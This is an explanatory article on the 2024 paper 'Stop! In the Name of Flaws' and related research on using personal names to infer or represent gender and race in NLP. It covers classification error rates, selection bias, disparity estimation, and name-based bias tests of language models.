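# "Stop! In the Name of Flaws": a critique of personal names as proxies for gender and race in NLP

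## The paper and the two uses of names it criticizes

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) is a review paper by Vagrant Gautam, Arjun Subramonian, Anne Lauscher and Os Keyes about personal names in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers in the field often infer a person's gender or race from their name. Gender and race, like ethnicity, religion and class, are sociodemographic attributes, which are social categories that people belong to or are assigned to by others. A name used in place of an unrecorded attribute is called a proxy, and the paper criticizes this use of names.

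The authors posted a preprint in May 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, published the paper that August in the proceedings of the Fifth Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP in Bangkok. The paper contains no experiment. The authors draw on anthropology, sociology, linguistics and onomastics (the study of names) to discuss problems of validity and then of ethics. They end with recommendations, written as questions for researchers considering using names this way.

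Gautam and colleagues argue that names are not a reliable proxy for sociodemographic attributes, because what a name conveys depends on the place, the period and the person. Studies that rely on the proxy, they argue, may therefore not measure what they intend to. They add that the resulting mistakes mostly harm people who are already marginalized, and that researchers should therefore not infer real people's identities from names alone.

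They take the "normative position" that such harm is not "acceptable collateral damage", least of all in research that aims at fairness. Gautam later revised the paper as a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (2026), and defended the dissertation at Saarland University that January. In the revised chapter, the authors mention that two of them, both gender-nonconforming, have changed their names to gender-neutral ones.

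They also concede that they did not systematically survey NLP papers. Their claim that bad assumptions about names are "rife" in the field rests on their own experience in or near it and on criticism of similar methods in other disciplines. The paper can therefore explain what is wrong with a practice but cannot establish how many NLP papers follow it.

### Why names carry social information

A personal name lets speakers refer directly to an individual and places that person in a category that matters in their society. The Icelandic surname Gunnarsdóttir helps to identify a particular woman and marks her as the daughter of a man called Gunnar. First names usually indicate such categories less explicitly. Gautam gives the sentences "Madeleine is petting a dog", "Julius is petting a cat" and "Rain has a pet snake". Many readers will picture a woman in the first and a man in the second, regardless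 of the people's actual genders, and may not recognize Rain as a name.

The authors accept that most societies tend to give girls and boys different names. They object that the link between a name and gender or race is loose and varies from place to place, and most of their background section consists of cases where the link changes or doesn't hold.

What a name indicates depends on place and time. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy but girls' names in Germany, where first names are so closely regulated that it took a court judgment to settle their use. South Indian names often indicate caste, which a researcher working with American categories would not think to look for. Gender-neutral names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel, and some names shift from one gender to the other over the decades.

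A Western-looking name is poor evidence of ancestry in several situations. Settler governments and institutions in the United States, Canada and Australia forced Indigenous people to take Western names. Many Chinese people adopt a Western name for conversation or work. Immigrant parents weigh asserting the family's origins through a child's name against sparing the child discrimination. Trans and gender-nonconforming people often choose a new name, which may not signal a gender. Obasi and colleagues (2019), cited in the paper, found that half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names picked a gender-neutral one.

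This last case is a problem for any method that learns from reference data, the records that link names to attributes, such as US baby-name registers or voter files. A baby-name register holds the name and sex recorded at birth. If someone later changes both name and gender, the register is not updated, and a tool that relies on it may assign them a gender that is not theirs (misgendering).

Cases like these prove that the link can fail. The failure rate varies a great deal with the population, and only a comparison with people's own answers can establish it.

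### Counting names and counting people

A less obvious difficulty is that people are spread very unevenly across names. The paper draws its evidence from *Some Methodological Issues in Quantitative Onomastics*, in which the sociologist Sasha Weitman published a breakdown of the first names in Israel's Population Registry in 1981. The registry then held about 4.6 million people and a little over 101,000 distinct names. Names with more than 100 bearers made up only 2.93 percent of the names but covered 91 percent of the people. About nine names in ten had ten bearers or fewer, and together these covered 3 percent of the people. On average, a name from the top group (1,000 bearers or more) belonged to some 5,000 people and a name from the bottom group to one or two.

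The figures cover everyone in the registry. Gautam and colleagues describe them as covering a hundred years of first names, but that was the span of Weitman's own research, which dealt with about two million Jews born in the country. The figures also count every spelling variant and clerical error as a separate name, which inflates the number of rare names. Correcting for this would probably change little. Weitman found nearly 10,000 trivial variants in his smaller data set, and removing that many from the registry's list would raise the share of common names only from 2.93 percent to about 3.3 percent.

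A statement about names does not carry over to people, or the other way round. A tool limited to the 2,966 most common names in the registry covers 91 percent of Israelis but only 3 percent of Israeli names, and a researcher who reports one figure as if it were the other will mislead readers. The remaining 9 percent of people, more than 400,000, may also differ from the rest. Weitman suspected that the differences between generations and groups might lie in the rare names that parents invent and that never catch on. If so, a study that drops rare names suffers from selection bias, a distortion that arises when the cases left out differ from the cases kept.

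The two ways of counting, by name and by person, can show opposite trends even for a single name. Over roughly 25 years, David rose from sixth to first place among Israeli boys' names, while the share of boys given the name fell because parents were choosing from a growing stock of names.

Weitman also argued, and the paper agrees, that a name is evidence about the parents who chose it, not the child who bears it, and only about large groups of parents, such as a generation or a class. Much of NLP instead uses names to infer things about the individuals who bear them.

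### Two uses of names in NLP

In the revised version in the dissertation, Gautam explicitly divides most NLP papers on names and sociodemographic attributes into two kinds. Some infer real people's attributes from their names, which is called name-based inference. Others use names as examples of a group, typically by putting a name in a text and testing whether a language model responds differently to, say, a Latonya and a Sarah. A name used this way is called a name cue, and the person it suggests usually does not exist.

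The two practices tend to produce different errors, which the chapter links to common ways of handling names that are weak evidence of an attribute. Researchers who infer attributes often give such a name the majority label. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60 percent female, they count every Miaoran as a woman. Assuming the 60 percent is right, four in ten of those labels are wrong, all in the same direction, so more data will not cancel out this systematic error. Researchers who need name cues more often discard the uninformative names, sometimes the majority of all names, which introduces selection bias.

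Two studies of NLP's own authors illustrate inference. Vogel and Jurafsky (2012), in *He Said, She Said*, labelled the gender of 12,692 authors in the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive of papers. They started with lists of names from several languages. For ambiguous names, they relied on their personal knowledge of the researchers, asked colleagues in Asia and checked photographs on personal web pages. They took another 1,287 labels from a baby-name website. They labelled 67.5 percent as men and 26.5 percent as women, and left the rest unlabelled. The share of women grew from 13 percent in 1980 to 27 percent in 2007.

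Gautam and colleagues fault this study for treating some names as "unambiguous". The criticism is a little harsh, because Vogel and Jurafsky used the word for names that appeared with only one gender in all of their lists, and they warned against relying on such lists alone. US census data gave Jan as a woman's name, but the Jans in the archive were men, and two authors called Weiwei were a woman and a man. A remaining weakness is that a label based on a photograph or a colleague's memory is a perceived attribute (the category other people assign to someone), which can differ from the self-identified attribute (the category the person gives when asked).

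Eight years later, Mohammad (2020) reused those labels in *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research*, a larger study of 44,894 papers. Mohammad added first names that belonged to one gender in at least 95 percent of cases, according to US birth records or a large list of biomedical authors. With the labels and names together, Mohammad could assign a gender to 28,682 of 37,733 authors (76 percent), and estimated that 29.7 percent of them were women. Papers with a woman as first author received fewer citations on average, even after controlling for experience and research area. Mohammad stressed that the aim was to estimate totals, not to determine anyone's gender, and acknowledged that automatic inference can misgender people.

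Mohammad used names both to count the women who write NLP papers and to test whether readers pass over women's papers. The count requires the authors' self-identified gender. For the test, perceived gender may be the better measure, since most people who cite a paper have never met its author and have only the name to go on. Gautam points out that Mohammad used names as a proxy for both kinds of gender, although the two need not match. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the abstract concept a researcher wants to measure. By that standard, names are better evidence for the citation result than for the headcount, though a name from which readers can't infer gender is no use for either.

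Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, give a clear example of name cues. They had two copies of the chatbot BlenderBot talk to each other for twelve turns, with one copy's opening line fixed so that it introduced itself by name. The names came from lists that linked them to women or men and, in some of the tests, to one of four racial or ethnic groups in the United States. Words such as "fashion" and "mall" were more common in conversations that followed a woman's name, and words such as "finance" and "poker" in those that followed a man's. In the first replies, 96 percent of uses of the phrase "real name" followed a name typical of Black Americans. A chatbot that keeps questioning whether such names are real does a small representational harm, which is harm from how a group is portrayed or left out.

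This experiment did not label any real person, so the charge of misgendering applies to it much less. Its results still depend on the assumption that the names stand for the groups. Smith and Williams themselves called names a "noisy proxy" and admitted that their two genders gave an incomplete picture. Their results show this noise. A name's gender had almost no effect on the conversation when US records split the name fairly evenly between the sexes. The effect was about ten times as strong for names that were over 99 percent one gender.

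*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) does not fit this division neatly. Gautam lists it among the tests of bias because the researchers trained programs to guess a person's occupation from an online biography and compared the results with and without "explicit gender indicators". But the 397,340 biographies described real people, and the researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text, not from the name. When they removed first names, they also removed pronouns and titles, so their comparison cannot show what the names alone contributed.

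The programs these four studies tested are long out of date, but both practices have carried over to large language models. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines such models as classifiers that assign people to demographic groups by name. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, drawn from US baby-name records and a data set on race. Some recent work itself distinguishes between names and people. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how language models break names into pieces, states that its demographic figures describe names in the aggregate and that a first name does not determine anyone's race or gender.

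## Inferring the gender or race of real people from names

Most tools that infer gender or race from a name look the name up in reference data and assign the majority label to everyone who has it. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77 percent of the Leslies in the reference data are women, the other 23 percent get the wrong label. That 23 percent is the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any method can achieve using only the name.

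The error rate depends on which records the tool uses. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, pooled 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries. In their data, the expected error in classifying the name Leslie by gender is 42 percent.

### One ambiguous name, counted three ways

Suppose that 1,000 people share a name that is 60 percent female, so 600 of them are women and 400 are men. They are part of a data set with 1,000 other people, 300 women and 700 men, whose names leave no doubt. The true share of women is 900 in 2,000, or 45 percent. A researcher who has only the names can treat the ambiguous one in three ways:

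| Treatment of the ambiguous name | Women counted | People counted | Estimated share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all 1,000 people as women | 1,300 | 2,000 | 65% |
| Drop all 1,000 people | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Count each person as 0.6 of a woman | 900 | 2,000 | 45% |

If 600 of the 1,000 people with a name are women, labelling all 1,000 as women produces 400 errors, all in the same direction. Dropping the name mislabels no one, but 60 percent of the people dropped are women, compared with 30 percent of those kept. Gautam and colleagues describe the first problem as systematic error and the second as selection bias, and they discuss only these two treatments. Counting each person as 0.6 of a woman gives the correct total of 600 but doesn't identify which people are women.

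Even the fractional count is wrong if the name is not 60 percent female among the people being studied. If the reference data contain equal numbers of women and men, a name that is 60 percent female is one and a half times as common among women as among men. With the same naming habits in a profession that is one-quarter women, only a third of the people with that name would be women. Among 1,000 of them, the researcher would count 600 women when there were about 333.

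Lockhart and colleagues report that women make up 56 percent of the American Sociological Association, but 83 percent of its section on sex and gender and 33 percent of its section on mathematical sociology. Using a single set of reference data would probably undercount women in the first section and overcount them in the second. If the reference data record only two sexes, non-binary people disappear from the count whichever treatment the researcher chooses.

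The tools measure something closer to perceived gender than to self-identified gender. A name's share of women reflects how parents and institutions have used the name, which Lockhart and colleagues describe as a cultural consensus. Evaluations of the tools often blur the distinction. Van Buskirk and colleagues report that their method matched about 96 percent of the gender labels in three data sets of researchers, but the labels in two of them, including Vogel and Jurafsky's, mostly recorded perceived gender. Only the third used genders that the researchers had stated themselves. Gautam and colleagues make the same complaint about several evaluations. The complaint is fair, because a tool and an annotator can easily misgender the same person.

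### Error rates against people's own answers

The paper's main evidence on accuracy is the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, which avoids this problem. They emailed 139,882 addresses of people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people (14 percent) took part. They then ran the respondents' published names through four gender tools and four race tools and compared the output with the respondents' self-reported gender and race.

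The most popular tool for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6 percent of people overall and misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Its error rate was 43 percent for Chinese women, compared with 13 percent for Chinese men. The rate was 57 percent for transgender people and 100 percent for non-binary people, for whom the tool has no label.

The tool misgendered 57 percent of transgender people, but that figure comes from only 97 people and mostly reflects the tool's lack of a non-binary category. Of the transgender people it misgendered, 92 percent were also non-binary, so it could not have classified them correctly. Among transgender men, the error rate was 8 percent.

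The errors for Chinese women have a different cause. The masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet, so a tool that receives only the Latin spelling can't tell them apart. *Who Gets Counted?* measured the effect on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin spelling, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. A tool that always chose the more common gender would have been right about only 79.7 percent of the people with these names.

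Race was harder to infer than gender. The best of the four race tools mislabelled 14 percent of respondents and the worst 53 percent. Gautam and colleagues misreport the overall error rates as ranging "from 4.6% to 86%", but 86 percent is the accuracy of the best race tool.

Their figures for particular groups are more accurate. They report error rates of 55 to 75 percent for Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, and under 10 percent for white, Chinese and Korean scholars. The survey also gives under 10 percent for the second set of groups. Its range for the first set is 55 to 80 percent, but that includes people who described their race as "Other", whom the paper leaves out.

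The true race errors are probably larger, because Lockhart and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched any of the categories a person had chosen. They also had to leave out the roughly 9 percent of respondents who skipped the question or described themselves in their own words, often because they live in countries where American categories make little sense.

A single correction factor cannot fix such errors, because the error rate varied with parents' education among Black and Indian scholars, and in opposite directions for the two groups. Scaling up the count of Black authors by a fixed factor would still leave comparisons between social classes distorted.

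High overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure for one group. Van Buskirk and colleagues guessed "male" for every name that was missing from all their reference data. The guess matched up to 77.5 percent of the labels, and in two of the three data sets it did about as well as NamSor, a commercial service, but it was wrong about every woman. Gautam and colleagues rightly cite this result as a warning, though such names belonged to only 1 to 3 percent of the researchers in the data.

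Van Buskirk and colleagues view name-based gender classification much more favourably than the paper that cites them, and argue that it can be a reliable part of research. Their best evidence comes from a data set that Vogel and Jurafsky had labelled. They estimated that 73.2 percent of authors in the data set were men, close to the 72.7 percent given by the labels.

The estimate was close because the tool mislabelled similar numbers of women and men, so the errors nearly cancelled. Equal error rates do not guarantee this. If a sample has 700 men and 300 women and the tool mislabels 10 percent of each, it labels 70 men as women and 30 women as men, and the researcher counts 340 women instead of 300. The test is also better evidence for counts of perceived gender than for counts of self-identified gender.

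### What confidence thresholds leave out

Many researchers try to avoid errors by keeping only the labels that a tool assigns with at least, say, 90 percent confidence. This removes ambiguous names, like the one in the example above, from the whole data set. When Van Buskirk and colleagues kept only common and strongly gendered names, their estimate of the share of men rose from 73.2 to 74.5 percent, moving away from the target. Such names belonged to 85 percent of the men but only 78 percent of the women.

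Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three gender tools on 11,999 people who finished international marathons in 2025 and whose self-reported gender the organizers had published. The most accurate, NamSor, mislabelled 4.8 percent of them, with error rates of 12.8 percent for runners from Asia and 0.4 percent for those from Europe. With a 90 percent threshold, it mislabelled only 1.1 percent of the people it still classified, but it left about a fifth of all runners unclassified, disproportionately those from Asia. A researcher who sets a high threshold to reduce errors may therefore be left with little data on Asia.

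In the United States, thresholds for inferring race mainly exclude Black people. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) uses census data on surnames. In that data, 94 percent of people called Rodriguez are Hispanic and 92 percent of people called Washington are Black, so both names pass a 90 percent threshold. Lee does not, because 44 percent of people with that name are Asian, 37 percent are white and 17 percent are Black. Few Black Americans have a surname as distinctive as Washington. Slaveholders gave names to the people they enslaved, and Black and white Americans still share many surnames.

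When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a 90 percent threshold to 1.6 million authors in the United States, every version of the method found far fewer Black authors than a fractional count did. They recommend the fractional count, but they also used it as their benchmark because they had no self-reports. Their comparison therefore can't show which count is closer to the truth.

A later study, *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), compared predictions of race from surnames and addresses with the race Florida voters reported when they registered. Giving each voter the most likely label overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities, which is the fractional count, understated the white share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

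A language model can label only the easier cases, as if it applied a threshold of its own. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Christian Pipal, Morgan Wack and Eva-Maria Vogel asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, for the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported it themselves. The model labelled half of them, and 89.3 percent of its labels were correct, the highest figure of any tool in the comparison. But these voters were easier to classify, since pyethnicity, a program trained on voter records, labelled 90.0 percent of the same people correctly. For the rest, Haiku usually refused or answered "Unknown". It gave no usable label to 75 percent of Black voters, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic voters.

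The missing labels also distorted a seemingly unrelated result, the age difference between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older, but using Haiku's labels gave a difference of more than ten years. Most of the excess arose because the Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than average, perhaps because distinctive first names are more common among younger people. Reweighting the sample by race would not help, since the selection happened within each race. Using pyethnicity's labels where Haiku gave none removed nearly all of the error.

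### Estimating differences between groups

Gautam and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the error of name-based inference in a new population without asking people about themselves, and that results without such a check "should not be taken seriously". Statistical methods that estimate differences between groups directly, without labeling individuals, are the hardest test of this claim.

Researchers often want to measure such differences, and labels estimate them badly. In the North Carolina sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Labels from every tool that Pipal and colleagues tried understated this gap, by 36 to 65 percent of its size. The fractional count, which estimates headcounts well, did worse, understating the gap by 58 to 81 percent.

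In a hypothetical town with two equally common surnames, 80 percent of people with surname A are Black and 20 percent are white, while the proportions are reversed for surname B. If 70 percent of Black residents and 20 percent of white residents are Democrats, the true racial gap is 50 points. A researcher who knows only names and party registrations will see that 60 percent of people with surname A and 30 percent of those with surname B are Democrats, a gap of 30 points.

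Labelling every A Black and every B white gives a gap of 30 points, because a fifth of each labelled group belongs to the other race. Chasalow and colleagues prove that, with two groups in one area, such labelling shrinks the gap by the sum of the two error shares, here 40 percent. The proof assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area. The fractional count gives 54 percent for Black residents and 36 percent for white residents, a gap of only 18 points, because it counts a fifth of every A's registration towards the white average, even when that A is Black.

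The town's data allow a better estimate. If *b* and *w* are the unknown shares of Democrats among Black and white residents, surname A gives 0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 0.6 and surname B gives 0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.3. The only solution is *b* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.2, which are the true shares.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a method for real data with thousands of surnames and a handful of racial categories. BIRDiE starts with the probability that each person belongs to each race, which an older method calculates from census surname tables and the racial makeup of the person's area. It then fits a statistical model of race and the outcome together instead of solving the equations exactly.

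The method assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. For example, a white voter called Smith must be as likely to be a Democrat as a white neighbour called Thomas. If so, any difference in party registration between surnames must come from differences in the racial makeup of the people who have them.

On the North Carolina sample, the most accurate of several versions of BIRDiE estimated the gap at 54.1 points, 1.2 points from the true figure. Some of the versions that estimated separate rates for each county did much worse, and one of them, which used surnames without addresses, was off by 12 points. In the developers' own test on a million voters from the same state, the true gap was 54.6 points. BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, compared with 32.5 from labels and 24.1 from the fractional count. The improvement is large in both tests,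 but both concern party registration in one state.

None of this helps label individuals. In the town above, the researcher learns that 70 percent of Black residents are Democrats but still can't tell which of the As are Black. Even the most accurate individual labels in *Who Gets Counted?*, which combined surnames and addresses with a language model's answers, were wrong for one voter in five. A method can also estimate a gap between groups well but misjudge the size of a group. Using surnames alone, one version of BIRDiE estimated the gap in party registration to within 3 points but put the Black share of the sample at 15 percent, when it was 25.

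The assumption about surnames also fails in some of the cases that matter most. If an employer turns down applicants because of their surnames, the name affects the outcome directly and BIRDiE's estimate will be wrong. McCartan and colleagues point out that the fractional count can then be better, as long as the researcher has all the information the employer used. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. "Asian" covers people of Indian and of Chinese descent, who have different surnames and, on average, different incomes, so a surname can predict an outcome even among people of the same recorded race.

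Researchers cannot test the assumption when they don't know anyone's race, as McCartan and colleagues acknowledge. Pipal and colleagues could look for violations only because the voters had reported their race. They found none, but describe the test as limited. The census tables that BIRDiE starts from also come from self-reports. The method therefore relies on self-reports for both its starting data and the test of its assumption, although the people under study need not have supplied them.

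I think this leaves the paper's claim mostly intact but too strong.

Without self-reports, researchers can't be sure how large the error is in a new population, but there are some warning signs. In *Who Gets Counted?*, the different versions of BIRDiE disagreed most when their estimates were worst. Researchers can check for such disagreement without knowing anyone's race, though agreement would not prove the estimates right. Pipal and colleagues know of no validated method of this kind for race outside the United States or for gender, which is what Vogel and Jurafsky, and later Mohammad, set out to measure among NLP authors.

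## Using names to represent groups in tests of language models

Testing a language model with names doesn't require guessing any real person's race or gender, so it avoids most of the errors of name-based inference. A researcher writes a prompt, such as a job application, and gives it to a model many times, changing only the applicant's name. If the model rates the application lower under names common among Black Americans than under names common among white Americans, the researcher interprets the difference as racial bias. The name must have caused the difference, since nothing else changed. It is harder to show that race caused it, and most objections to the design concern this inference from name to race.

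### The résumé experiment behind the design

The design comes from economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé might go out under a name like Emily Walsh or one like Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names one for every 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight additional years of experience did.

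Bertrand and Mullainathan found distinctive first names by comparing the names of Black and white babies in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not perceive that way.

The survey shows why name cues are a reasonable tool here. An employer reading a résumé, like a reader deciding which paper to cite, can discriminate only on perceived race, because the name is the only cue. The experimenters therefore did not have to guess how a real Lakisha Washington would describe her own race. The same argument applies to a language model that screens résumés. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* points out that chatbots also receive names from user profiles, stored memories and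 email signatures. A difference between names in a test may therefore also affect real users. A user called Jamal who gets worse advice than one called Greg has a legitimate complaint, whatever the reason for the difference.

Gautam and colleagues accept part of this argument. They do not object to studying which concepts a model associates with a name, or how people perceive names, but they call it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about groups from imaginary people. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same distinction. They write of racial differences for convenience, but state in a footnote that they technically measured effects of "the racial soundingness of names".

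### What else a name conveys

A name can suggest a person's age and class as well as their gender and race. In *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, Simonsohn (2015) compares Jennifer and John, two names from a well-known experiment on gender. Jennifer was the most popular name for American girls from 1970 to 1984, while John has been among the top 30 boys' names for 120 years. At the time, readers would probably have pictured Jennifer as about 40 and John as no particular age.

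Using many names for each group helps with accidental differences like this one in age, which tend to average out, but not with differences that affect the whole group. Distinctively Black names suggest low social status, unlike typical white names, so longer lists would have the same problem. Simonsohn suggests comparing Jamal with a white name of similarly low status, such as Billy Bob, or not using names at all.

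Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated the objection about class. For each name, they looked up the share of mothers who had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names chosen by less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks. In all four groups, those names tended to receive more, though no correlation was strong enough to rule out chance. Among Black women's names, 77 percent of the mothers of Aishas had finished high school, compared with 31 percent of the mothers of Latonyas, yet Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2 percent and Latonya one of 9.1 percent. Simonsohn replies that a noisy measure of class and a small sample cannot show that class played no part, which is a fair objection given that each group had nine names.

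Mullainathan told Simonsohn that it was not clear researchers should control for status, since status and race are correlated in real life. I think each is right about a different question. Someone who wants to know whether applicants with distinctively Black names are at a disadvantage should leave the class associations in, because real applicants face them too. A comparison with a low-status white name like Billy Bob is better for finding out whether employers react to race in particular.

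*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. The ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender, so two researchers who choose different names for one group may be testing different things. Researchers can partly address this problem by using the ratings to pick names that differ in perceived race but are otherwise similar.

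Choosing only distinctive names also introduces selection bias. The nine names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used for Black women covered 7.1 percent of Black girls born in Massachusetts, and the nine for Black men covered 3.1 percent of Black boys, which they considered a rather large segment of the Black population. But more than nine in ten Black babies had other names, and the experiment did not measure how employers treat applicants whose names do not suggest a race.

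### How models split names

Some differences between names affect only language models. A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The program that divides the text, called a tokenizer, may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into two pieces, so the model receives rather different inputs for names that look almost the same to a human reader. If tokenizers split Black Americans' names more often, a researcher could mistake an effect of splitting for an effect of race.

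An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of the race associated with a name from the effect of splitting the name into several tokens in BERT, an early language model. They gave it multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which changing a person's name should not change the answer, and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled it for each name. For Nichelle, wrong answers containing "violent" misled the model 183 times out of 5,457. The pattern of such errors distinguished Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token, and also distinguished names of different token lengths within the same group. Race and splitting therefore each had a separate effect, although the results were weaker for two other models of the period.

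*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* measures the imbalance in 12 current tokenizers, using first names from Florida's voter register. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2 percent of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. The figure was 64.8 percent for white men's names and 12.1 percent for Black women's names. Black-associated names were still less likely to be single tokens after the researchers adjusted for the names' frequency and length.

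The researchers also matched 200 pairs of names, with both names in each pair from the same racial and gender group. The two names were similar in frequency and length, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. The models gave systematically different probabilities for the two types of name to words such as "excellent" and "worried" when assessing, for example, a fellowship applicant or a patient. The researchers do not conclude that splitting a name into several tokens causes the differences, because they could not see how often each name occurred in the models' training data.

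Bhetwal and colleagues, by contrast, found the number of tokens in a name had no visible effect on which names their models chose. They judged this from a graph and then left token length out of their statistical analysis, so their finding is weak evidence against the other two studies. Matching names by token length is a sensible precaution, but An and Rudinger's results suggest it would not remove the racial differences.

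### Comparing names with other cues

Another way to check a name cue is to signal the same group in different ways and see whether the results agree. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The imaginary users asked whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on race or gender, and allowed the models to reply only with "yes", "no" or a number.

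They used four kinds of cue, including names. From each of three published lists, they took the 50 first names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Selecting names this way also brings in associations with religion and national origin. For example, the most distinctively white names include Yitzchok on one list and Stavros on another.

The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as a possible answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black". Where the table gives a range, it covers the different lists or data sets for that cue.

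| Cue | How the prompt indicated a Black user | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | A note that the user is Black | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.1 |
| First name | A note giving a name such as Tyrone | 8.6–35.6 | 4.7–11.2 | 0 |
| Dialect | The question in African American Vernacular English | 9.7 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Earlier conversation | A Black user's previous chat with a chatbot | 0.2 | 0.1–1.7 | 0 |

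Names were therefore a weak indication of race, even though the researchers had chosen the most distinctive ones. But a model may respond to a cue without connecting it to a race. OLMo2 never answered "Black" for the prompts in dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its advice than in the other two models' advice.

Tonneau and colleagues then measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with using no cue, and correlated these changes between cues. The correlation was about 0.99 among the three lists of names, although they had few names in common. It was about 0.84 between names and explicit statements, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

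The high agreement between the lists is poor evidence that they measure a reaction to race. The changes caused by Black-associated names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with those caused by white-associated names, so most of what the lists have in common must be the models' reaction to receiving any name at all. The agreement is still good evidence that the exact choice of names matters little to the overall pattern of answers.

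To measure bias, the researchers compared the average answers for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions, one favouring Black users and the other white users, by margins too large to be explained by sampling error. The same was true of gender in eight combinations. A researcher relying on a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The differences were small, and even the largest was a ratio of about 0.92 or 1.08 between the two groups' average outcomes.

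Names did fairly well in this comparison. They rarely departed from the majority direction for race and never did for gender, whereas dialect departed from it in six of the nine combinations for race and earlier conversations in five. The study therefore does not show that names are the worst cue. But a cue can agree with the majority and still be inaccurate, and the three lists of names made up a large part of that majority because the researchers compared at most eight cues in each combination. Names also tended to show little difference between Black and white users, as one would expect from a cue that models seldom connect with race.

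In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in seven models. They tested 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. Groups received significantly different answers in only one combination when the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) included the user's name, but in 20 when users stated their age, gender or race.

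Weeber and colleagues' results for non-binary people support the criticism that names cannot represent everyone. They had no names that indicate a non-binary person, so they used unisex names, which produced no significant differences by gender. Testing only names would have missed the clear differences that other cues, especially explicit statements, revealed for non-binary users in six of the eight tasks. For example, models more often advised these users to seek medical care.

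A test with names may still be the right one for a system that processes résumés, because names are part of its input. For a chatbot that is not given its users' names, dialect and earlier conversations are more relevant, and finding no bias in a test with names is little evidence that the chatbot is unbiased.

### How the form of the question matters

Results also depend on the task the model is given. Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates.

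The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk reported. In hiring, further tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in Lukk's study, but the tests in lending and triage were not sensitive enough to do so.

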